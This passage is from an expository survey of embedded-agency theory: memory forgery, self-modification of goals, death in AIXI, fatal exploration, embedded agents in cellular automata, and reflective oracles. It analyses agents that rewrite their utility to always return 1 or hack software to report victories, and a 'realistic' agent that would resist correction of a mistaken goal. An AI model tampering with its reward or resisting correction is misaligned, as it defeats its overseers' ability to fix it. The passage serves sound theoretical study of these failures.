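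Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), model this by letting the environment write the agent's entire memory at each step. They prove that an agent can detect some forgeries. An agent that follows a fixed rule can recompute what it would have done at each point in its log. If the log records it opening the right-hand cupboard first, but its rule would have picked the left-hand one, the log is false.

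But they also prove that the environment can tamper forever without leaving such a trace. For example, it can repeatedly let the log grow by 100 entries, delete the last 50 and change the last remaining observation. Every action in the shortened log is still one the agent would have taken. After 10,000 steps, the robot has a consistent log of about 5,000 entries, and the environment has tampered with it about 100 times.

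With a reliable clock, the agent could tell that the log is too short. But Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can still give a reward-seeking or prediction-seeking agent infinitely many false histories of the right length. The behaviour of these agents eventually becomes predictable, so a false history can include the actions they would have taken. A knowledge-seeking agent's actions never become predictable, and with a clock it should detect all but finitely many false histories. Orseau and Ring argue for these claims about particular agents but do not prove them.

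A further theorem concerns whether an optimal agent needs to act at random. With a fixed boundary it doesn't, because some policy without randomness is always among the best. It may have to once the world can edit its memory. Suppose the tea robot has two drawers to choose from and loses its memory after every try. The guest notes which drawer it opens on an early try and from then on puts the teabags in the other one. Because its memory is blank each time, a robot with a fixed rule always opens the same drawer and never finds them, whereas a robot that flips a coin finds them half the time.

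Orseau and Ring's reply is an agent that knows its memory may be false. For each possible world, it asks how often that world would leave it with the memory $m$ that it now has:

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_t \gamma_t\,\frac{N_q(t,m)}{|\mathcal{A}|^t}.$$

Here $w_q$ is the starting weight of world $q$, $\gamma_t$ is a weight for step $t$, included because the agent can't be sure what time it is, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of the $\gamma_t$. $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions, and $N_q(t,m)$ counts the action sequences of length $t$ after which world $q$ leaves the memory $m$. The formula treats all past action sequences as equally likely, because the agent can't calculate what it did without already knowing what it remembered at the time. This assumption is crude, because no sensible robot would produce most of those sequences. Orseau and Ring suspect that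 there is no perfect way to assign the probabilities.

An agent can also use its surroundings as memory. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, prove that certain observations, which they call artifacts, reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. If the tea robot leaves each cupboard door open after searching it, the open doors show where it has looked, but the robot loses that record if a guest closes them.

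### Rewriting the goal

Everything so far assumes that the agent keeps its original goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model an agent that chooses its next utility function or policy as part of each action. How the agent uses this power depends on how it values the future, and they define three ways to value it.

Suppose the tea robot can install a utility function that always returns 1, after which it would stand still. Its present utility function assigns making tea an average value of 0.6 per step and standing still a value of 0.05.

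| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Value of rewriting | Value of not rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | The present one | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it installs | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent predicts that it will keep making tea either way, so it is indifferent and might rewrite itself by accident. An agent like AIXI, whose equation assumes that the same rule will choose all later actions, is normally ignorant in this sense. The realistic agent refuses because it predicts that its successor would not make tea.

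Everitt and colleagues prove all three results in general form. They show that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by that function in all the situations it actually reaches. If a successor policy would act worse after some percept that might occur, keeping the present policy would have a higher expected value, so an optimal agent would not install that successor. The same argument applies at every step of the agent's life, so the designer doesn't have to add a penalty for self-modification.

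Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. Typing a certain command instead of a move sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. A realistic agent doesn't use the command, because its successor would stop trying to win. It might still hack the chessboard software to report victories. The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the percepts that go into it, so the delusion box remains a problem.

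The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that its percepts depend only on its outward actions, not on its program. Omega breaks the second assumption by inspecting the program. In the Precommitment game, a realistic agent should replace its program, and its value function would assign a higher value to doing so if its beliefs allowed for Omega's inspection.

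The realistic agent seems to be the best available answer to this check, but it protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one. If the designer accidentally wrote a utility function that counts any hot brown liquid as tea, the robot would resist attempts to correct it. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent might also remove its own exploration routine, because exploring usually lowers the utility it expects.

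### Rewards and the risk of death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) adopt the interpretation of AIXI's missing probability as the chance of death. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like a state in which it gets a reward of 0 forever.

The value of 0 for death follows from the mathematics, not from a designer's choice, and it stays at 0 when the designer changes the other rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome. Suppose the tea robot expects 0.6 per step from making tea and can also destroy itself by pouring the kettle into its own chest, which is worth 0. It will make tea. If the designer then subtracts 1 from every reward, tea is worth −0.4 and death is still worth 0, so the robot destroys itself. Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that knows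 its environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

Designers can fix this by modelling death as an explicit state and deliberately choosing its reward. Martin and colleagues also consider using negative rewards as a safety measure, so that an agent would shut itself down once it was capable of doing so. They admit that a suicidal agent is dangerous in its own way. If it has a body, it could injure people nearby while trying to destroy itself.

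An agent that doesn't know its environment can also become too confident that an action is safe, because it never observes its own death. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that reaching over the kettle is perfectly safe and that each reach has a 1 percent chance of destroying the robot. Each reach it survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.99. After 100 reaches, it gives that hypothesis a probability of 27 percent, and after 500, less than 1 percent. If the risky hypothesis is true, the next reach still has a 1 percent chance of destroying the robot.

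The robot's reasoning is correct. Of 1,000 robots in safe kitchens and 1,000 in risky ones, all of the first group and about 366 of the second would survive 100 reaches, so 27 percent of the survivors are in risky kitchens. But those 366 robots underestimate their own risk. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the course of action it follows, goes to zero whatever the true risk is. AIXI may still believe that other actions are deadly. For example, an agent that never steps off a cliff gets no evidence that stepping off is safe, so it keeps avoiding it. A robot could correct its overconfidence with outside data, such as failure reports from other robots of the same model.

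### Exploring until something breaks

Extra exploration lets agents such as BayesExp and Thompson sampling approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this exploration is fatal under fairly mild conditions.

The basic arithmetic is simple. If each new action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the robot, and the risks are independent, its chance of surviving 1,000 of them is

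$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

The robot's chance of surviving 5,000 trials is about 0.7 percent, and it approaches zero as the trials continue. This depends on the risk not shrinking. If the risks were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the robot would have a one-half chance of surviving forever. The theorem therefore requires a recurring situation in which some fixed course of action has at least a certain fixed chance of destroying the agent.

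The harder part of the proof shows that the agent will keep trying such actions. Suppose the tea robot has poured water into its chest vent three times, was lucky each time, and never does it again. There is a computable world that matches everything the robot has seen, but in which a fourth attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. An agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable world must do so in that one too, so it can't stop at three. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts and to any computable course of action. Cohen and colleagues call this result the "Try Everything" lemma.

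So the agent is eventually destroyed, or it reaches a position where it can no longer destroy itself. The second outcome is called incapacitation, because an agent that can't reach any pen, stove or staircase has lost most of its abilities. The proof assumes that the true world never offers nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found such a world could stop exploring. For the known agents of this kind, including BayesExp and Thompson sampling, the conclusion holds without that assumption.

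Seen this way, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks sensible. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a 50 percent probability to that step never coming. With a discount constant of 0.9, the best policy tries the second action early. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the step will never come rises to 99 percent. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent chooses the first action.

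In an online discussion of the theorem, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal*, Wei Dai asked why we shouldn't just use an agent that is optimal by its own prior, as AIXI is. The reply was that nearly every policy is optimal under some universal prior, so this alone doesn't tell us whether the agent will balance learning and staying alive well. Another participant proposed that the agent explore only where it is confident that nothing permanent can happen. The robot could then try an unfamiliar tea but not an unfamiliar liquid on its circuit boards. That sounds right, but it relies on the agent's own judgement of what is permanent, and an agent that has survived many risks will judge too many things to be safe.

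Cohen and colleagues prefer to have a mentor do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, calls on the mentor less and less often and eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor. This is also true of the mentored learner that Cohen and Hutter described with Vellambi in the same year, but Mentee plans over an unlimited future instead of in fixed episodes.

Mentee was also tested in a simulation on a 10 × 10 grid, where each cell had a 20 percent chance of holding a reward dispenser and a 20 percent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and a similar agent called Inq, and it called on the mentor in about 7 percent of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison favours Mentee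 because only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were, though providing that knowledge is the purpose of a mentor. Mentee can still destroy itself when it does what it thinks best, so only its exploration is as safe as the mentor.

### The checks in one table

| What the modeller exposes | Step that fails | Behaviour to look for | Best reply | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
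| Program | Percepts depend only on actions | Misses rewards that require a particular program | Run the agent in a virtual machine and protect the backup | Thought experiment with game code |
| Inputs | Utility depends on percepts that the agent can alter | Fakes its reward or blinds its sensors | Score actions that tamper with inputs | Mostly arguments |
| Memory | The agent tests hypotheses against a true record | Trusts false logs and repeats predictable choices | Allow for forgery and sometimes act at random | Theorems, with arguments about particular agents |
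| Goal | The same rule chooses all later actions | Changes its goal on purpose or by accident | Judge the new policy by the present goal | Theorems |
| Survival | Death has a fixed reward of 0 and leaves no data | Seeks death when rewards are negative; grows overconfident after each escape | Set the reward for death explicitly; use other robots' failure reports | Theorems |
| Exploration | Optimality in every computable world requires trying everything | Repeats dangerous actions until destroyed or incapacitated | Let a mentor do the exploring | Theorems and a small simulation |

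## Letting the world store and run the agent

AIXI's program sits on a private tape outside the world, where steam can't reach it. In their 2012 model of space-time embedded intelligence, Orseau and Ring remove this tape in two steps. First, they store the agent's code and memory in the world, which can then rewrite them, but a computer outside the world still runs the code. Then they make the world run the code instead of the outside computer.

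### The world stores the code

At step $t$ the robot's memory holds a program $\pi_t$, which includes everything the robot remembers. The outside computer runs this program, however long that takes, and produces a proposal $\pi'_t$ for what the memory should hold next. The world takes the proposal as input and returns $\pi_{t+1}$, the program the memory will actually hold next.

Suppose the tea robot has found the left cupboard empty. It proposes its current program, plus a note of this fact, as its next program. The world may store exactly that, lose the note because steam damages the memory, or install an update that a technician has just sent. The model no longer needs separate actions and percepts, because a command to the arm is a part of the proposal that the world reads, and a camera image is something the world writes into the memory.

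The value of the present program is

$$V(\pi_t, h_{t-1}) = \sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h_t)\big[\gamma_t\,u(h_t\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1},h_t)\big]$$

Here $h_t$ lists all programs and proposals up to step $t$, and $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$ is the probability that the current program makes a given proposal. The modeller describes the world by $\rho$, which gives the probability of each program the world might return. The utility $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1 over all steps. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value.

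Orseau and Ring call this a space-embedded agent. Unlike AIXI, it can expect, for example, that its owners will give it faster code or a new sensor. It may also have a reason to change its own code. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* contains a proof that an optimal agent with enough computing power never needs to replace its policy, but the proof, like Everitt and colleagues' theorem, doesn't cover worlds whose behavior depends directly on the agent's code.

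Hibbard suggests a partial defence for the memory. A robot with a small store that the world can neither read nor change could keep a secret key there and use it to compute a checksum for all its ordinary memory. A forger without the key could not produce a matching checksum. This would help a real robot, but in the model it brings back a small private tape, which the robot would have to protect.

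### The world runs the code

The outside computer is still unrealistic, because it can finish any calculation before the world changes. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, illustrates the problem with a game in which the agent is penalized for heating up, as it was by Omega in the variant of the Precommitment game. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one, or do a very long calculation to crack the box and take all ten, but a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

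If an outside computer does the calculation, nothing near the box warms up and the agent collects ten prizes. The modeller would have to work out separately how much heat the calculation should have produced to get the right answer, whereas if the world itself runs the program, the heat is one of the program's effects. An agent that cracks the box without overheating with probability $p$, and otherwise overheats, should try only if $10p > 1$.

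So in the second move, Orseau and Ring replace $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$, the outside computer's contribution, with a probability that the world supplies. The world now turns the program into a proposal and the proposal into the next program, so the two steps merge into one. The result is the space-time-embedded agent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

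$\Pi$ is the set of all programs, $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits, $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of programs before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence through step $t$.

AIXI's equation has a maximum at every step because the agent chooses again each time, whereas this one has a single maximum, over the first program. Everything the robot later "decides" is part of what the world does with that program, so $\rho$ already includes it. Orseau and Ring accept that, as a result, only whoever writes the first program makes a genuine choice, and they add that the programmers are part of the world too.

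For example, suppose one program works right over the steaming kettle and earns a utility of 1 per step, but at each step steam has a 10 percent chance of erasing it, after which it earns nothing. Another program keeps its distance and earns 0.6 per step in safety. If the weights start at 0.1 and shrink by a tenth at each step, the first program is worth about 0.47 and the second 0.6. In a model where steam couldn't affect the program, the first would be worth 1 and would be the better choice.

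The model doesn't need a separate time limit, because the water can boil away while a slow program is still computing. It does need a limit on the length of the initial program, because before the robot has seen anything, a longer program can always hold prepared answers for more kitchens, so there may be no best program of finite length. In practice this limit, $\tilde l$, is the number of bits that the programmers are willing to write. After the first step, the program's length depends on what happens in the world. The program might grow far beyond $\tilde l$ if the robot gets a bigger disk, or most of it might be erased. Hibbard notes that even the limit on the initial program would be unnecessary in a finite world.

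Orseau and Ring also describe the model as a Turing machine with several tapes. The world is the only machine, whereas Hutter gave the agent and the world a machine each. The agent's tape is one of the world's work tapes, and the world reads and writes it like any other.

### An agent made of cells

Their clearest example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change at once by the same rule. The best known is John Conway's Game of Life. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. This rule and the starting pattern determine everything that happens afterwards.

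The agent starts as a square block of $\tilde l$ cells, and the cells around it can be in any state. A critical part of the agent is called its "heart", and the utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise. The best agent is the starting block whose heart survives longest on average. With $\tilde l = 100$, there are $2^{100}$ possible starting blocks, or about $10^{30}$.

Let the heart be a 2 by 2 square of live cells. Each cell has three live neighbours, so in an otherwise empty grid the heart lasts forever. But gliders, five-cell patterns that travel diagonally across the grid, can destroy it if they hit it. Suppose that at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a glider arrives on a path that would destroy the heart. An undefended heart then survives about 1,000 steps on average. If the other 96 cells form a defence that absorbs nine out of ten of these gliders,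 it survives about 10,000. Such a defence is plausible because Life has a seven-cell pattern, called an eater, that absorbs a glider arriving on the right path and then regains its shape. With $\tilde l = 4$, the heart would fill the whole block, leaving no cells for defence.

An eater contains no description of the heart and has no goal. Orseau and Ring point out that the utility function is part of the definition of value and need not appear anywhere in the agent. The agent's boundary also becomes unclear once the grid starts to change, because cells interact with their neighbours and the heart may drift from where it began. They therefore suggest interpreting $\pi_t$ after the first steps as whatever part of the world the utility function takes as input. For the tea robot, that part could include the guest's cup.

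The grid also shows how little such an agent can know. An effect can spread by one cell per step, so what happens to a 10 by 10 block over the next 100 steps can depend on the 44,100 cells in a 210 by 210 area. The agent has only 100 cells to store information about them.

### No program wins in every world

With a fixed boundary, agents such as BayesExp approach the best possible result in every computable environment. Orseau and Ring remark that no reward-seeking agent can match every other agent in this way once the world contains its code. For any program $\pi$, some world reads the robot's code and gives a reward of 0 at every step if the robot started with $\pi$ and 1 otherwise, so $\pi$ can never catch up by learning.

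This can't happen with a fixed boundary, because two agents that send the same actions receive the same percepts. Rewriting itself doesn't help $\pi$ either, provided that the world keeps a record of which program came first. But the result depends on the program's text. If the world compares programs letter by letter, a copy of $\pi$ with one idle instruction added would behave identically and receive the full reward. The remark therefore shows that "best in every world" is no longer a usable standard, not that $\pi$ is a bad program. A modeller has to decide how likely each world is, and $\rho$ represents that decision in the equation.

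### What to put in place of ρ

Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Hibbard objected earlier that the framework gives no way to calculate $\rho$. Soares adds that $\rho$ must already contain our beliefs about the world, so the model explains little about how an agent inside a world could form such beliefs. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

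They do suggest a candidate, a universal prior adjusted for whatever we know about the real world. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, works out a version of this. He treats each $\pi_t$ as a complete state of a mind, gives every sequence of such states its probability under the universal prior, and then conditions on the state $a$ that the agent is in now. The value of being in that state becomes

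$$V(a) = \sum_b w(b\mid a)\,u(b),$$

where $b$ ranges over all mind-states. The weight $w(b\mid a)$ is roughly proportional to $2^{-K(b\mid a)}$.

So $\rho$ can be filled in, but not neutrally. The formula does not require $b$ to be a later state of the same robot. If a robot with nearly the same program is making tea next door, its utility counts almost as much as the first robot's own. A mind-state that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much. Leuenberger welcomes this and uses it to discuss copied minds and utilitarian ethics. But an engineer who only wanted to predict what steam does to a processor would probably not expect the formula to also specify whose welfare matters. The formula also depends on the choice of reference machine, as the universal prior does.

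In MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, Demski and Garrabrant object that the equation defines a good agent as the one a superintelligent designer would pick when looking at the whole world from outside. Emmy can't step outside her world to do that. Orseau and Ring regard the outside view as an advantage, because it avoids the puzzles of an agent that reasons about itself. The designer computes the value of each program and picks the best, which may or may not reason about itself, depending on which works better in its world.

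The model defines exactly what a designer is trying to achieve, and it shows that some goals, such as building an agent that is best in every world, are impossible. It also lets us ask questions that have no meaning when the boundary between agent and world is fixed, such as which worlds would be likely to produce a given agent. But Wyeth and Hutter seem right that it is not yet a theory of intelligence. An engineer who knew $\rho$ well enough to solve the equation would already know nearly everything about the kitchen, and the equation doesn't show how a robot with limited memory could learn it.

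### A finite agent in an unbounded world

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) start from that limited memory. They want a setting in which an agent of any size always has more to learn, because the world that contains it is larger.

Their world, a universal-local environment, has infinitely many cells, of which only finitely many are non-blank at any time. It is universal because its changes can carry out any computation. It is local because every cell follows the same rule, which depends only on a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life meets both conditions.

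An agent in such a world consists of three finite groups of cells, which hold its input $x$, its output $y$ and its internal state $\theta$. One function gives the output, $y = \pi(x;\theta)$, and another gives the next internal state, $\theta' = u(x;\theta)$, where $u$ is now an update rule instead of a utility. The world's rule computes both functions. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent is equivalent to one that exchanges actions and percepts with a partly visible world if its input cells include everything outside it that can affect its internal state within one of its steps. The usual loop between agent and environment is then one way of drawing a boundary around some of the world's cells.

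For the tea robot, this means that anything that crosses the line counts as input, including steam on the processor, and any resulting change to the internal state counts as an update. The model therefore includes damage, but represents it the same way as learning.

The agent's size limits what it can do and observe. An agent with ten internal cells, each holding one of two symbols, has 1,024 possible states, so if its input never changes, it must begin to repeat itself within 1,024 steps. An agent also can't observe details smaller than its own input cells. The world may need several steps to compute one step of the agent, in which case the agent always reacts late.

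### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues don't give the agent a task such as making tea. They score how much it keeps adapting, using a measure they call interactivity. Let $b_t$ be the agent's behaviour at step $t$, meaning its input and output together. Over the next $T$ steps, its interactivity is

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1}).$$

The first term is the complexity of the future behaviour alone, and the second is its complexity given the past behaviour. Interactivity is high when the future behaviour is complex in itself but mostly predictable from the past. Here are possible interactivity values for three robots whose behaviour over some period takes up 10,000 bits.

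| Robot | Future alone | Future given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 20 bits | 20 bits | 0 |
| Moves by coin flips | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits | 0 |
| Keeps revising a complicated routine | 10,000 bits | 3,000 bits | 7,000 bits |

They use the world itself as the universal machine that defines $K$, which at least ties the choice to the agent's surroundings. They then prove that, apart from constants, the highest interactivity an agent can reach lies between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity. If so, a larger agent can always do better, but no agent can do as well as possible once and for all.

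The upper limit seems to hold only if the agent produces its own input, an assumption that the definition doesn't include. The proof treats behaviour as something the agent generates, but behaviour includes input, which comes from a world without limits. Suppose a robot with ten bits of memory faces a screen that repeats a random film of a million bits. After the first showing, the next is complex in itself but entirely predictable from the past. The robot's interactivity is then about a million bits, far above its capacity, though it has learned nothing. Martin and colleagues also found experimental evidence that learning agents use their surroundings as memory, so counting internal cells can understate what an agent remembers.

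### The experiments

$K$ is uncomputable, so the experiments use prediction errors in its place. A predictor learns to forecast the agent's future behaviour. One copy of the predictor is then frozen while another keeps learning, and the interactivity score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. To score well, the agent has to produce behaviour that is new to the predictor but learnable. A film that the predictor had already memorised would score zero, so this version avoids part of the problem with the definition.

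The test had no external world. At each step, the agent saw only its previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and chose its next action. It planned 10 steps ahead. The researchers compared two kinds of neural network with up to 4 layers. One was linear, meaning each layer only computed weighted sums. The other used ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and let a network represent more complicated functions.

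The linear networks kept up their interactivity. They produced slowly changing waves, which a fixed predictor could follow only for a short time. The ReLU networks collapsed and produced actions with no predictable pattern. Making the linear networks wider helped slightly, and adding layers helped a lot.

The ReLU networks probably failed because of the training rather than a lack of capacity, since they can represent more than linear networks can. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that they were hard to train because the training method has to trace the effect of each change through all 10 planned steps, which makes a 4-layer network behave like one with 40 layers. The experiment is useful evidence about which networks can keep learning, but it is weak evidence about agents inside a world, because it included no world that could surprise the agent or overwrite its memory.

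### Cognition as a set of facts

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that treating a mind as software is a mistake, which he calls computational dualism. The same program can succeed on one machine and fail on another, so a claim about a program's intelligence has no definite meaning unless it specifies the hardware. His main example is AIXI's dependence on a reference machine. He tries to avoid the mistake by describing mind, body and environment in the same terms.

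He starts with a set $\Phi$ of possible states of the world and assumes nothing about their internal structure. A *declarative program* is any set of states, and it is true in exactly the states it contains. For example, "The kettle has boiled" is the set of all states in which the kettle has boiled. $P$ is the collection of all declarative programs.

A real system can't register every fact, so Bennett gives it a finite *vocabulary* $\mathfrak{v}$, a selection from $P$. The tea robot's vocabulary would be the facts its hardware can register or bring about. A *statement* is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together. A *completion* of a statement adds zero or more facts to it. A statement's *extension* $E$ is the set of all its completions, and its *weakness* is the number of them, so a weaker statement rules out less.

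Take a vocabulary of four facts: the kettle has boiled, the pan has boiled, water goes into the teapot, and the radio is on. Any combination is possible, which makes 16 statements. A *task* consists of some inputs and the completions that count as correct. Let the only input be "the kettle has boiled". It has eight completions, and the four in which water goes into the teapot are correct.

A *policy* is also a statement, and it is correct if adding it to the inputs allows exactly the correct outputs. Two policies pass:

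- "Water goes into the teapot" has a weakness of 8.
- "The kettle has boiled and water goes into the teapot" has a weakness of 4.

Bennett's rule is to pick the weakest correct policy. Suppose the kettle breaks and the robot boils water in the pan. The first policy still gives the right result. The second requires a boiled kettle, so it fails. The weaker policy carries over to the new task because it contained only what the old task required.

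### Bennett's upper bound and the choice of vocabulary

Bennett equates intelligence with generalising from few examples, and he claims two upper bounds on it. The first is that, within a fixed vocabulary, no rule for choosing policies generalises better than picking the weakest correct one. The second is that the best vocabulary is the one with the greatest *utility*, which he defines as the weakness of the weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. In the example, the utility is $8 - 4 = 4$. Utility is greatest when the vocabulary is all of $P$, which lets the system express every possible fact.

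The first bound still depends on the choice of description language. Suppose the language has two narrower facts, "kettle water goes into the teapot" and "pan water goes into the teapot", instead of "water goes into the teapot". After the same lesson, the weakest correct policy is "kettle water goes into the teapot", which is no use when the water is in the pan. The robot saw the same examples and followed the same rule, but it learned less because of its vocabulary.

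The bound also assumes that every task expressible in the vocabulary is equally likely. Bennett argues that any other assumption would mean that the environment prefers some goals to others. But a different vocabulary yields a different list of tasks, so the meaning of "equally likely" depends on the vocabulary. People also do prefer some goals. For example, guests ask for tea far more often than for most of the things a robot could do with a kettle.

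The second bound does better, because $P$ contains every fact and leaves no vocabulary to choose. Bennett concedes that no finite system can reach it. A world with only ten states already has 1,024 declarative programs, of which 512 are true in any one state, and those 512 alone can be combined into more than $10^{154}$ statements. If there are infinitely many states, counting completions no longer ranks policies in any obvious way. The bound also depends on what counts as a separate state of the world, a question that physics might settle but that nobody has settled yet. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, describes the approach as moving the problem of interpretation outside the environment. That seems a fair description, but it means the approach does not solve the problem.

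For an engineer, the formalism still has one advantage over an arbitrary reference machine. The tea robot's vocabulary depends on its sensors, motors and memory, which somebody can inspect and change. According to *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), a larger vocabulary can express weaker policies, but the number of possible policies grows exponentially with it, and so does the search for a good one. A system with a small vocabulary therefore does best if its simple statements are also its weak ones. This would explain why preferring short descriptions often works even if length itself doesn't matter.

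Bennett reports that in tests on binary arithmetic, policies chosen for weakness generalised 110 to 500 percent better than those chosen for simplicity. This supports weakness as a practical rule in a small domain with a vocabulary that suits it, but doesn't test the upper bounds. The bounds also don't support his suggestion that artificial general intelligence will be safer than people have feared, since a system could fall far short of the best possible generalisation and still be dangerous.

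The formalism can describe steam reaching the robot's computer, as a state in which the facts that made up its policy are no longer true. But it has no rule for how one state leads to another and no probabilities for such events, so we can't use it to calculate whether the robot should avoid the kettle.

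## Letting the agent predict itself and agents like it

If the kitchen has a second robot with the same hardware and program, then to plan around it, the tea robot has to predict an agent that is also predicting the tea robot. A model in which the world runs its agents can include both robots, but it doesn't specify what either should believe about the other or about its own later choices. Most attempts to specify these beliefs start from AIXI and expand the set of possible worlds it considers.

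### Why AIXI is missing from its own list

The worlds AIXI considers are those that a program can simulate, and no program can simulate AIXI. It therefore cannot consider a kitchen that contains a second AIXI, or a complete description of its own future behaviour. AIXI cannot be simulated because it chooses actions by comparing the exact values of different plans, and each value depends on infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing another percept. A computer can keep improving its estimates of two values, but if they are close together, it may never determine which is larger.

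In such a kitchen, AIXI gives the true world a probability of zero (it lacks a "grain of truth"), so the theorem that its predictions become accurate doesn't apply. AIXI might still predict the second robot well, but this isn't guaranteed.

Adding the missing agent to the list doesn't solve the problem. If robot A adds robot B's policy, A's beliefs change, and its best policy may change too. B then has to add A's new policy, which may change B's best policy and make A's list out of date again. The list must already contain the best policies of agents whose beliefs are based on it.

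Game theorists have known about this problem since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer described it for repeated games. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) recounts a small example from that work in which the problem is solved. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown step, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to such an opponent is a strategy of the same kind. For instance, a player who expects the opponent to start defecting at step 50 may do best to start at step 49.

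That list covers a single known game and one narrow type of opponent. The list of all possible strategies is too long, because there are uncountably many, so no prior can give each one a positive weight. For lists of intermediate size, game theorists mostly proved impossibility results over the next two decades.

### Predicting actions along with percepts

The most direct repair is to treat the robot's own actions as more data to predict. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent called joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior to the whole history of actions and percepts. Programs gain or lose weight according to how well they predict both the robot's actions and its percepts, whereas in ordinary AIXI only their predictions of percepts count. When joint AIXI considers an action, it therefore gives more weight to the programs that predicted that action, and uses the new weights to predict what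 comes next.

This can go wrong in a very simple environment. The robot has two actions, 0 and 1, and its reward is equal to the action it takes. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident of this rule. Infinitely many times, it gives the correct reward a probability at least a fixed amount below 1. No program can produce this sequence, so one has to imagine an adversary choosing the actions.

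A small change to the prior, normalising it, removes the failure. Normalising divides the probabilities of the possible next percepts by their sum, so no probability is left for the percepts ending. For example, if the mixture assigns 0.6 to the correct reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, leaving 0.39 unassigned, normalising raises the probability of the correct reward to $0.6/0.61 \approx 0.98$. With a normalised prior, joint AIXI becomes certain of the next percept in any computable environment that is deterministic and never stops, whatever actions the adversary picks.

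Together, the two results imply that the probability of the wrong reward shrinks to zero even without normalising, since normalising is enough to fix the prediction. All of the lasting shortfall is probability that isn't assigned to any percept. So the robot does learn that the light follows the switch, but it repeatedly gives a substantial probability to there being no next percept, which in this family of models can represent its own death.

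We can't tell from either result how joint AIXI would behave in a kitchen, where it would choose its own actions and might never produce the adversary's sequence. The positive result covers only environments without chance, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to others. They had to assume an adversary because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than any hypothesis on its list. The list therefore can't include joint AIXI's own way of choosing actions, so joint AIXI still has no grain of truth about itself.

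### Oracles that sometimes flip a coin

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they could not work out themselves. Usually an oracle answers questions only about programs that don't use it. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, will output 1 with probability greater than a given number $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

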